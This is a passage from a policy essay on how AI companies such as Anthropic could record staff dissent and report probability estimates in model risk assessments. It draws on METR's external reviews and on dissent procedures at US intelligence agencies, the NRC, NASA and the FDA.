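Reviewers also have to trust much of what they are told. During the pilot, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, as it had done with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. One was that Anthropic knew of no other information that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be. METR published the list but could not publish the answers. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into newer models.

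METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, a sensible safeguard that takes little effort, since employees are the most likely to notice a false answer. Hearing from staff directly proved harder. METR interviewed only one employee for the pilot, and in its account of the February 2026 review it mentions no interviews, only Anthropic's summaries of its follow-up with survey respondents.

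These methods work best on honest mistakes, like the miscommunication about training in 2025. They would not reliably catch a company that set out to mislead its reviewers, and they could easily miss a single tester's doubt if it never made it into the documents.

Most of the reviews also came too late to affect the release. METR's review of the pilot report appeared five months after Anthropic launched Opus 4. By then the company had also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover. Bowman said the first report took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. He hoped later ones would be faster.

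The next reviews were faster, but they still came after the model's release. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report about five weeks after the model came out, and its review of the section on automated research after three months. By then Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview, and METR noted that its findings did not apply to that model.

Anthropic's current rules would shorten the delay without removing it. Anthropic will send a report to formal reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and ask the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will already have approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having external reviews finished before the board and the Trust review the report, and that it may eventually require this.

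An earlier review would lack evidence from public use, so it would often be less favourable. That is a good reason to have one, because executives would learn how weak their case was while they could still run more tests. Some models will have to be reviewed without such evidence anyway. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, the strongest model in its August report. Months of uneventful public use helped persuade METR about Opus 4.6, but anyone who reviews Model 2 will have to rely much more on what Anthropic's own staff have seen and are willing to say.

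## How other fields record dissent

US intelligence agencies, nuclear regulators, space engineers and drug reviewers also have to judge dangers that nobody can measure directly, and their specialists often disagree. All four fields have formal ways to record dissent, but none has solved the problem. Officials have printed dissents but dropped them from the public version, and have answered dissents at length without changing anything. Some dissents never reached the people making the decision.

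### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question such as whether a country is building nuclear weapons. An agency that disagrees can add its own view to the estimate, but an individual analyst who disagrees has to persuade her agency to do so. The agencies don't have to agree before the estimate is issued, and nobody has to answer the dissent.

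In October 2002 the agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) include three dissents:

- The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, found the evidence inadequate to show that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to acquire nuclear weapons.
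- The Department of Energy agreed that the nuclear programme had restarted, but thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were probably not part of it.
- Air Force intelligence did not agree that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

A reader of the full estimate could see who disagreed and about what, but one further dissent was easy to miss. The agencies wrote on page 24 that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore", and INR's view that the claims about Africa were "highly dubious" did not appear until page 84.

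On October 4, three days after the estimate, the CIA director published a white paper, an unclassified version for Congress and the public. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two:

| Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that" Iraq has some biological agents | Iraq has some biological agents |
| The Department of Energy thinks the tubes are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" specialists believe the tubes are probably for conventional weapons |
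| Air Force intelligence disagrees about the drone, and explains why | "Most analysts" believe the drone is probably for biological weapons |
| INR has an alternative view of the nuclear programme | No mention |
| The agencies have "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile | No mention |

The word "most" obscured how evenly the agencies were split and how much expertise the dissenters had. Four agencies thought the tubes were for a nuclear programme and two did not, but two of the four mainly collected intelligence and did not weigh evidence from every source. The agencies that did weigh all the evidence were split two against two. The doubters included the Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts. The agency that dissented on the drone also had the most relevant expertise.

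Officials had explanations for these edits. The intelligence officer in charge of the white paper told the committee he had advised against "we" for reasons of style, because he didn't know who the named author would be. Other officials said they never mention disagreements between agencies in unclassified papers. If Iraq learned that some US experts believed the tubes were for rockets, it would know this was a plausible cover story.

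The committee found no evidence that the administration had pressured analysts to change their judgments, but it concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented those judgments to the public. It also noted that a 1998 white paper had expressed uncertainty without "we", using phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

Some of the edits made Iraq look less dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) points out that the white paper lacked some of the estimate's alarming claims, such as the judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. But someone had also added the claim that Iraq might use biological weapons "against the US Homeland" to a sentence that did not include it in the estimate.

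Outsiders could discover this only because the classified version existed. The CIA director had resisted producing it, according to *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004). Senators who had read both versions protested, and within days the CIA declassified more of its analysis.

A dissent procedure can't help when everyone makes the same mistake. The agencies recorded other dissents, but none printed a dissent from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was the largest error. PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) notes that nobody had found the weapons by July 2004.

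Haste also seems to have kept at least one dissent from being recorded. The agencies wrote the estimate in three weeks, though such documents normally take months. An INR analyst who disagreed with the estimate about the drone told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the failure to join the Air Force's footnote was probably "an example of the speed of the process".

### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

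The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, lets individual employees dissent. One procedure, called non-concurrence, applies to a document that is still in draft. NRC (2020) describes how it works:

1. An employee who wrote, contributed to or must review the draft first discusses the disagreement informally. If that fails, she fills in a form with her reasons and the alternatives she proposes.
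2. Her supervisor reads the form, signs it and may add comments, including agreement.
3. If she wants a written answer, a coordinator summarises her objections, and she corrects the summary until they agree on it.
4. The coordinator writes an answer that an independent reader could follow. Everyone who has to approve the draft receives it with her form, and those who have already approved can change their minds.
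5. A senior manager, normally above the person who will sign the document, approves the answer.

The document normally can't go out until this process is finished. In rare cases, a manager can sign it earlier after consulting the NRC's enforcement director. Managers are not allowed to blame the employee for the delay. If the document is going to the NRC's commissioners, the employee's form goes with it.

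The public may see much less. The employee can ask the NRC to publish her form, but managers decide whether to do so. If she is persuaded and approves the document, it carries no sign that she objected, though the NRC keeps the form. This is a good way to handle a withdrawn doubt, because it preserves the record without advertising a mistake.

Employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion to challenge a position the NRC has already adopted. Under the rules in NRC (2023), a panel of normally three experts reviews the opinion, and the dissenter can suggest names for one seat. The panel writes a report, but a senior official makes the decision and doesn't have to follow the report. The NRC aims to finish within 135 business days. Employees, but not contractors, can then appeal to the agency's top manager, which may take another 77 business days.

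This procedure can be too slow to affect the decision being challenged. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with only one. The owner asked for 21 days and later 62, the NRC agreed, and at least one member of its staff filed a formal objection. Under the current target, a decision on the objection would come after about six months, long after the 62 days ended.

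### How well the NRC's procedures work

Staff seldom use either procedure. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that they file fewer than a dozen differing professional opinions a year. The NRC's poster *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* charts non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that stops at 25 a year. The agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions annually. Staff probably settle most disagreements by talking, as the rules intend, but some may keep quiet.

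Surveys suggest that fear is part of the reason. The figures come from an NRC study, although Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. In 2015, 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year after voicing a different view. According to the study, there may have been five reports of reprisal in three years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* adds that only 15% of staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion.

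A widely reported figure from a 2016 survey is much weaker evidence because, as Lochbaum concedes, it could rest on one person's answer. Utility Dive reported that all the dissenters who answered the survey felt they had lost work assignments and promotions.

The NRC's own results are more favourable but also come from very few people. In an assessment described by NRC (2014), nine of the 12 remaining dissenters replied, and all nine said management had heard their views. Being heard is one of the procedure's aims, but the replies don't show whether anyone changed a decision.

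In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that assessments in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found that staff feared reprisals for using the programme. By 2019 the NRC was considering a new way for staff to report retaliation, and its 2023 rules refer to a policy on such reports.

In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a study for the NRC, Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 complaints about the agency's two dissent procedures. Dissenters mostly complained that the procedures didn't work well, while the managers who ruled on dissents mostly complained that the procedures took too much effort. Many interviewees agreed that the agency would keep the procedures even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer.

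Harrison used the NRC's tracking systems to confirm the complaints about delay, but the systems held no data on the other complaints, such as those about reviewers' independence. So there is no good public measure of how often a dissent improves a decision. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended faster handling of differing professional opinions and more ways to settle them without escalation.

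### Challenger, Columbia and NASA's formal dissent

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was far below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, and the engineers feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen and leak. NASA managers disputed the advice. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

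The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had originally advised against it or that its engineers still opposed it. Lower-level managers had treated the matter as settled. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer.

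The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to fail and kill its crew. The answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers were right, and roughly one in a million if the managers were. The engineers' estimate was much closer, but an official who heard only the managers' figure had no way to know that the engineers had a different one.

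The commission printed Feynman's findings as an appendix under his name, which made them a kind of minority report. By his own account, he had threatened to take his name off the commission's report unless it included them.

In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later identified three unsuccessful requests for images of the shuttle in orbit, which might have shown the damage. The engineer Rodney Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but did not send it to his superiors. Managers wanted evidence of a danger before they would seek images, and the engineers needed the images to get that evidence. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement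 to prove that it is safe.

NASA later adopted a formal procedure for dissent. The agency acknowledges in its training material, *Dissenting Opinions*, that before past accidents, people had held technically sound views that decision makers never heard.

NASA sets a fairly high bar for dissent. According to its *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a dissent must have a sound rationale and be important enough for higher managers to review, and it counts only if the person asks for a formal decision. "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" is not enough. NASA changed the name to "Formal Dissent" in 2020. *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) explains that a dissent can rise through successive levels of management to the head of the agency.

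Under NASA's project rules, the two sides of a disagreement write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and present these jointly to the next level up. Managers should resolve the dissent before acting if possible, but a project manager can go ahead at risk after telling higher management. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that engineering, safety and health experts also have their own lines of authority up to the agency's head, separate from the managers responsible for the project. An engineer can therefore raise an objection without going through the manager whose schedule it threatens.

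In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" for launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come loose and damage it. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, heard them out and decided to launch. Neither appealed, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but this doesn't show that the two were wrong, since a flight with a 1 in 100 risk of disaster usually succeeds. Unlike the officials who approved the Challenger launch, Griffin knew about the objections when he made his decision.

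### Published disputes at the drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes much more of its internal disagreement. Its scientists sign written reviews of a new drug, and the agency normally releases these if it approves the drug. A reviewer can also appeal a decision to a board made up mainly of ombudsmen and chaired by the chief scientist. The board mostly reviews the process. According to a published FDA file, it asks whether the dissenter had a chance to raise concerns, whether officials considered all the relevant evidence, and whether to send the dispute back.

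In 2016 the FDA had to decide whether to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. Ellis Unger, whose office normally made such decisions, wrote in a memo that the review team had unanimously opposed approval. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, overruled them.

Unger and Woodcock disagreed about what the evidence meant. According to the Exondys label, average dystrophin in one trial rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that Unger thought patients would need 10% or more to benefit. Woodcock rejected any such minimum and thought a clear increase in some patients was enough.

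Unger appealed and objected to how Woodcock had handled the case. BioPharma Dive reports that staff thought her early involvement had discouraged scientific debate. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, circulated a draft ruling in her favour, which Unger and the acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, criticised, according to the Pink Sheet. Califf still deferred to Woodcock, explaining that he had no expertise beyond that of the people already involved. Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Aftermath* notes that he also thought a political appointee should not interfere. The last appeal therefore mainly settled who had the right to decide.

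The FDA announced the approval only after Califf had ruled, and released the dissenting memos with it, so patients and doctors could read the strongest case against the drug in the dissenters' own words. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that the FDA also required a new trial to test whether the drug preserved patients' ability to move.

The dispute over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, followed a similar course. One of two large trials suggested a benefit and the other did not. In November 2020, ten of eleven outside advisers voted against treating the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA's statistical reviewer was also unconvinced. The FDA published the statistical review before the vote, but as an appendix to a largely favourable document it had prepared jointly with Biogen, the drug's maker.

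The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 because the drug reduced a protein in the brain, and the agency thought this reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Three of the agency's advisers resigned. The agency later released internal reviews that included its statisticians' objections. Publication didn't change the approval, but it gave doctors and insurers a reason to be cautious. Few patients received the drug, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab.

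### The systems compared

| | Who may dissent | Form | Who must answer | Does the decision wait? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimates | Agencies | A footnote or alternative view | Nobody | No | Usually nothing, or a shortened version |
| NRC non-concurrence | Employees who work on the document | A form attached to the draft | A senior manager, normally above the signer | Normally yes | The form, if the employee asks and managers agree |
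| NRC differing professional opinion | Employees and contractors | A written opinion on an adopted position | A senior official, after a panel reports | No, the position is already in force | The case file, on the same conditions |
| NASA formal dissent | Individuals on a project | A statement by both sides | The next level of management, up to the agency's head | If possible, but managers can proceed at risk | Usually nothing |
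| FDA scientific disputes | Agency scientists | Signed reviews, memos and appeals | The centre's director, then the commissioner on appeal | It did for eteplirsen | Most of the file, if the drug is approved |

The FDA has the best system for preserving dissent, yet officials overruled the dissenters in both of its best-known disputes. NASA publishes very little, but a dissent there can reach someone who can stop a launch. So an AI company could publish every objection and still release the same models.

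*Stifling Dissent*, a survey of US agencies by the watchdog group POGO, distinguishes agencies that only make sure leaders know about a dissent from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. POGO found few public cases in which any of the agencies' dissent channels led to change.

That finding probably makes the procedures look worse than they are. When an NRC employee objects to a draft and her colleagues fix it, the published document shows no sign of the dispute, but when they overrule her, she has a reason to seek publicity. So the cases outsiders know about are mostly failures, and nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

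The cases still suggest that a dissent must meet three conditions to have a chance of changing a decision. It has to arrive before the decision, which is the main advantage of non-concurrence over a differing professional opinion. It has to reach someone who can say no and who doesn't depend on the manager pressing to go ahead. And someone has to answer its substance. Thiokol's engineers spoke up in time and their employer could have stopped the launch, but nobody was required to tell the final decision makers that the engineers still objected.

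Who bears the burden of proof may matter as much as the procedure. If dissenters had to show that a model is dangerous, an AI tester would be in the same position as Columbia's engineers, because she may need more testing to show it. Under a fairer rule, the tester would say what test could settle the matter, and the company would explain why it shouldn't run that test first.

### What an AI company could borrow

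Unlike the NRC and the FDA, an AI company sells the product it assesses. Morton Thiokol is a closer comparison because its engineers judged the risk, but its managers had a customer to please and signed the recommendation. An AI company needs a dissent procedure more than a regulator does, but it also has more reason to weaken one.

The NRC's form would be easy to copy. A tester who worked on an assessment could state what she disputes, why, and what she would write instead. A colleague would summarise her objection, and she would correct the summary so that "I put this at 30%" could not turn into "some uncertainty remains". The NRC's procedure for contractors is also worth copying, because outside testers see some of the most important evidence.

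Deciding who should answer a dissent is harder. At the NRC, someone senior to the person signing the document normally answers, but Anthropic's chief executive, who helps approve its risk reports, has no manager. An unresolved dissent would have to go to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approval, whereas staff feedback now goes to them afterwards.

The release should also wait for the answer, but the NRC's procedure would be too slow to be useful here, because Anthropic surveyed its staff about three successive models within 135 business days, or about 27 weeks. A company could, for example, promise a written answer within ten business days and let the board allow an earlier release if waiting would itself be dangerous. Otherwise a single employee could delay a model by filing one weak objection after another. The NRC can partly prevent this by refusing to reopen an issue without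 significant new information.

NASA's high bar for dissent would reduce the number of dissents, but it would be a mistake for AI risk assessments. A tester who thinks a finding is right but stated too confidently might well say she can live with the decision, and her doubt should still go on record. A company could keep two grades of dissent, one that requires a recorded answer and another that also holds up the release.

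Companies should publish dissents by default, because a company that can choose will have good reasons to leave things out. The company could print each unresolved dissent with its reply and let the dissenter remain anonymous. It could remove details that would help an attacker, as the intelligence agencies wanted to do with the tubes, but it should still say that specialists disagreed and about which finding. The executives who overruled the dissenter should not decide whether to remove anything more.

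The white paper also suggests that a summary reporting a finding should include any unresolved dissent from it and the dissenter's field of expertise. "Most assessors agreed" is inadequate if the only biologist disagreed. This rule would have helped readers of the Opus 4.6 system card, which gives the final survey count long before the original answers.

Someone would also have to check whether the procedure works. The company could count the dissents it receives, how many lead to changes and how many employees report retaliation, and an outside auditor could verify the figures. A low count alone would prove little, as the NRC's experience shows. Harrison found that the FDA's survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions much more visible, which suggests that staff speak up more readily when they can see what happened to earlier dissenters.

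The best-known proposals for AI companies contain parts of such a system. The "Right to Warn" letter asked for an anonymous channel. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) recommends separating the teams that build AI systems from those that oversee risk, and having an internal audit team report to the board. This structure resembles NASA's separate technical authority and would give a tester someone to approach outside her chain of command.

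*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to proposing a minority report. It suggests that whoever reviews a developer's argument that a system is safe should also review a "risk case", an argument that it is not. A company that assigned someone to write one would get a written opposing view even if no employee volunteered. But someone assigned to argue against release may miss what worries a tester who has read the transcripts, and executives may find her easier to dismiss than the tester. None of these proposals gives an individual tester the right to attach her own dissent to the published finding.

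## Stating confidence and disagreement in numbers

A written dissent records one person's reasons, but somebody has to volunteer to write it. A company could also ask every assessor for a probability and print the answers beside the official finding. Readers would then see how sure the group was and how much its members disagreed.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable the assessors think an outcome is, and confidence is how strong their evidence for that judgment is. Someone about to toss an ordinary coin puts the chance of heads at 50%, and eight heads in a row should barely change her estimate. Someone about to toss an unfamiliar bent coin might also start at 50%, but she has much weaker evidence for it. If she thinks every possible bias is equally plausible, eight heads in a row should move her to 90%.

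Two AI companies could each put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 10%, one after months of testing and the other after a week of impressions. The second company would learn much more from another week of tests, but readers can't tell that from the 10%.

US intelligence analysts must distinguish likelihood from confidence. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015) sets out seven levels of likelihood, each with a range of percentages. Confidence depends on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the subject. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also tell readers about significant differences in judgment, such as a dispute between two agencies.

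The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar scale, set out by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The two bodies give the same words different meanings:

| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
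| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |

Intelligence analysts call a 40% chance "unlikely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". In Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, "unlikely" covered any probability below 50%.

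Neither scale suits catastrophes very well. The US scale has no term for anything below 1%, and the IPCC's lowest term covers both one in 200 and one in a million. For risks below 1%, an AI company would do better to give a number, such as "about 1 in 1,000".

The IPCC's treatment of confidence is more useful here because it includes disagreement. Scientists rate their evidence as limited, medium or robust and their agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five confidence levels. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they print those two ratings without a confidence level. They normally give a likelihood only if their confidence is high, and they must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. An AI company that followed this guidance would have to report any disagreement within its team alongside the finding.

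Intelligence agencies have found confidence levels hard to use. NIU (2024), a review by the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, reports that agencies defined the levels differently, senior readers found them confusing, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. Confidence also overlaps with probability, because a very high or very low probability already requires good evidence. The paper gives a deliberately nonsensical example in which analysts say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this judgment.

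A claim that rules out a risk can have the same fault. If a company has only weak evidence that a risk is "very low", it should usually raise the estimate rather than add "with low confidence". METR handled this better in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and added that it would have been less confident without evidence from the model's first weeks of public use, so readers know which evidence to watch.

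### How readers misread "unlikely"

Defining probability terms helps only if readers know the definitions. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 924 volunteers read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each with a term such as "very unlikely". The volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the percentage the writers had in mind. One group saw only the terms, another could click on a link to the official table of definitions, a third could hover over the term to see its percentage range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the term.

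The researchers measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 points they covered together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with hovering and 66% with brackets. Fewer than half of the people with the link clicked on it.

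Mandel and Irwin (2021) pointed out in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that this measure unfairly penalized readers who gave narrow ranges. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% was within the official range of 55–80% but scored only 60%. When Mandel and Irwin counted such answers as full agreement, the average score rose to 51% with words alone and 82% with brackets. The order of the formats stayed much the same, and brackets still did best by a wide margin.

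Readers disagreed most about negative terms. Their best estimates varied by about 21 percentage points (one standard deviation) for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but by only 13 for "likely" and "very likely". AI companies mostly need the negative terms, because a rule-out is a claim that something is unlikely.

Readers also take probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than the writers intended. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a study with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages, in which every sample of the public misread the IPCC's statements in this way. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the error in all the samples, and Budescu recommends always doing so.

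A figure like 5% may frighten people, which is a common objection to publishing numbers, but the words "very unlikely" can alarm them more because readers tend to take them to mean a higher chance than the writer intended. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. An AI company should also state what the probability refers to, because a headline writer may mistake a 5% chance that a model could automate research for a 5% chance of a catastrophe.

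Another objection is that "12.5%" sounds like a measurement when it is a guess. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main report series in January 1976, according to a history published by the CIA, and later dropped the experiment. A Canadian intelligence unit had more success between 2004 and 2011 by writing chances out of ten, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that its analysts resisted at first, partly because percentages might look scientifically calculated, but got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments. Rounding deals with most of this objection. An assessor who can't tell 12% from 15% can write "10–20%", which is still far more informative than "unlikely".

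A range can be ambiguous, as *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, observes. "Between 10% and 90%" could mean that every expert is unsure, or that some estimate 10% and the rest 90%. To show which, a company has to publish the individual estimates or at least describe how they are distributed.

### Private estimates and second thoughts

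Asking people for a number in a meeting would bring back the problems of silence and conformity. Researchers have developed procedures to avoid this, starting with the Delphi method in the 1960s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. A newer version, the IDEA protocol, takes its name from the steps "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Applied to a rule-out, it would work like this:

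1. An organiser recruits a varied group and defines the question, for example "What is the chance that this model could do an entry-level researcher's job today?"
2. Each assessor studies the evidence alone. She privately writes down the lowest plausible answer, the highest, her best estimate, and how sure she is that the truth lies between the first two. She also gives her reasons.
3. The organiser shows everyone the full set of estimates and reasons under code names.
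4. The group discusses the differences. Members check that they understood the question in the same way, question each other's evidence and look for reasons why they might be wrong.
5. Each assessor privately gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
6. The organiser combines the second estimates with a formula.

The company could then publish the spread of estimates as well as the combined figure.

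The private first round matters most for getting doubts recorded. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that climate scientists write down their own assessments before discussing them. A tester who has already written down 40% has an estimate to explain, but if she first hears three colleagues say 5%, she may never mention hers.

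The discussion can still cause herding, because people may move towards the majority without learning anything new. IDEA reduces the pressure to conform by not requiring agreement. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, for example, participants scored future issues anonymously in both rounds and did not seek consensus, so that peer pressure would not distort their judgments. A company could also publish the estimates from both rounds. If they ran from 5% to 90% before the discussion and from 5% to 10% after it, readers could ask what the people who gave high estimates had learned from the discussion.

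IDEA would also have avoided the main flaw in Anthropic's follow-up to its Opus 4.6 survey, which was that Anthropic questioned only the people who gave worrying answers. Under IDEA, all assessors see the reasons and can revise their estimates, so one who said 5% because she misread the question can correct herself too.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested how accurate the protocol's results are. They asked 76 people 14 questions about the near future of the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would find on a particular reef, and later compared the answers with what happened. They randomly assigned the participants to eight groups, and 58 people completed both rounds.

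Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate after the discussion, 36 became more accurate and eight less accurate. The improvements were mostly small. Averaging estimates helped more, and in the second round six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. People were somewhat overconfident. The ranges they gave should have contained the truth 80% of the time, but in the first round they contained it 69% of the time.

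In a study by Hemming and colleagues, years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict forecasters' accuracy, and peers did not recommend the most accurate participants. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average. A company therefore has little reason to give extra weight to its most senior or most certain assessor.

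These results are encouraging, but they come from quantities that somebody measured within months. All eight groups also had the discussion, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from hearing other people's reasons and how much from thinking again. Nobody has shown that the protocol makes people better at judging whether an AI model has crossed a threshold.

### Sixteen estimates and four summaries

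Suppose 16 staff estimate the chance that a model has crossed a threshold. After discussion, eight say 5%, four say 20%, three say 40% and one says 90%. The company could summarise their answers in several ways:

| Summary | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 15 of 16 think it unlikely | Whether the 15 meant 5% or 40% |
| Mean | 20.6% | That half the group said 5%; sixteen people at about 21% would give the same result |
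| Median | 12.5% | How high the highest estimates were; it would be the same if the person at 90% had said 21% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 14.7% | That one person was almost sure the model had crossed |

The last method uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 5% becomes 1/19, 20% becomes 1/4, 40% becomes 2/3 and 90% becomes 9. Multiplying all 16 odds together and taking the sixteenth root gives about 0.172, which converts back to a probability of 0.172 / 1.172, or 14.7%.

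*Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many methods of combining experts' predictions on three sets of real forecasts. It found that most methods performed about equally well, although many beat the simple mean and median. The mean is sensitive to extreme answers and often drifts towards 50%. The median ignores extreme answers, which helps unless they are right. In earlier studies, averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, had done better than the usual benchmarks.

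None of these formulas can replace the list of individual estimates. If only the person at 90% has read the key transcripts, the others should read them too, whichever average the company prefers. A number also doesn't include the reasons behind it, so she still needs a way to attach a written dissent.

### A 10% limit or a majority

For the same set of staff answers, the choice of decision rule can matter more than the choice of average. If the company rules the capability out whenever a majority thinks it unlikely, the model passes by 15 to one. If the company rules it out only when the combined probability is below 10%, the model fails, because the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all above 10%.

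A majority rule is easy to explain, but it treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Suppose adding unnecessary safeguards causes a loss of *C* and a wrong rule-out causes a loss of *L*. The company should add the safeguards when the probability that the model has crossed is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If the losses are equal, this cutoff is 50%, which is roughly the one staff apply when they vote "likely or unlikely". If the loss from a wrong rule-out is nine times as large, the cutoff is 10%. If it is 99 times as large, the cutoff is 1%, and in this example even the estimates from the least worried half of the staff would be above it.

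The company should choose both the formula and the limit before it sees the answers. If the person at 90% left the group, the mean would fall to 16.0%, the geometric mean of odds to 11.7% and the median to 5%, so the model would pass only if the company used the median. Some forecasters move a group's combined estimate further from 50%, because averages of good forecasts tend to be too cautious. Multiplying the logarithm of the odds by 1.5 would turn 14.7% into 6.7%, and the model would pass. Each of these choices is defensible, so a company that made them after seeing the answers could probably get the result it wanted.

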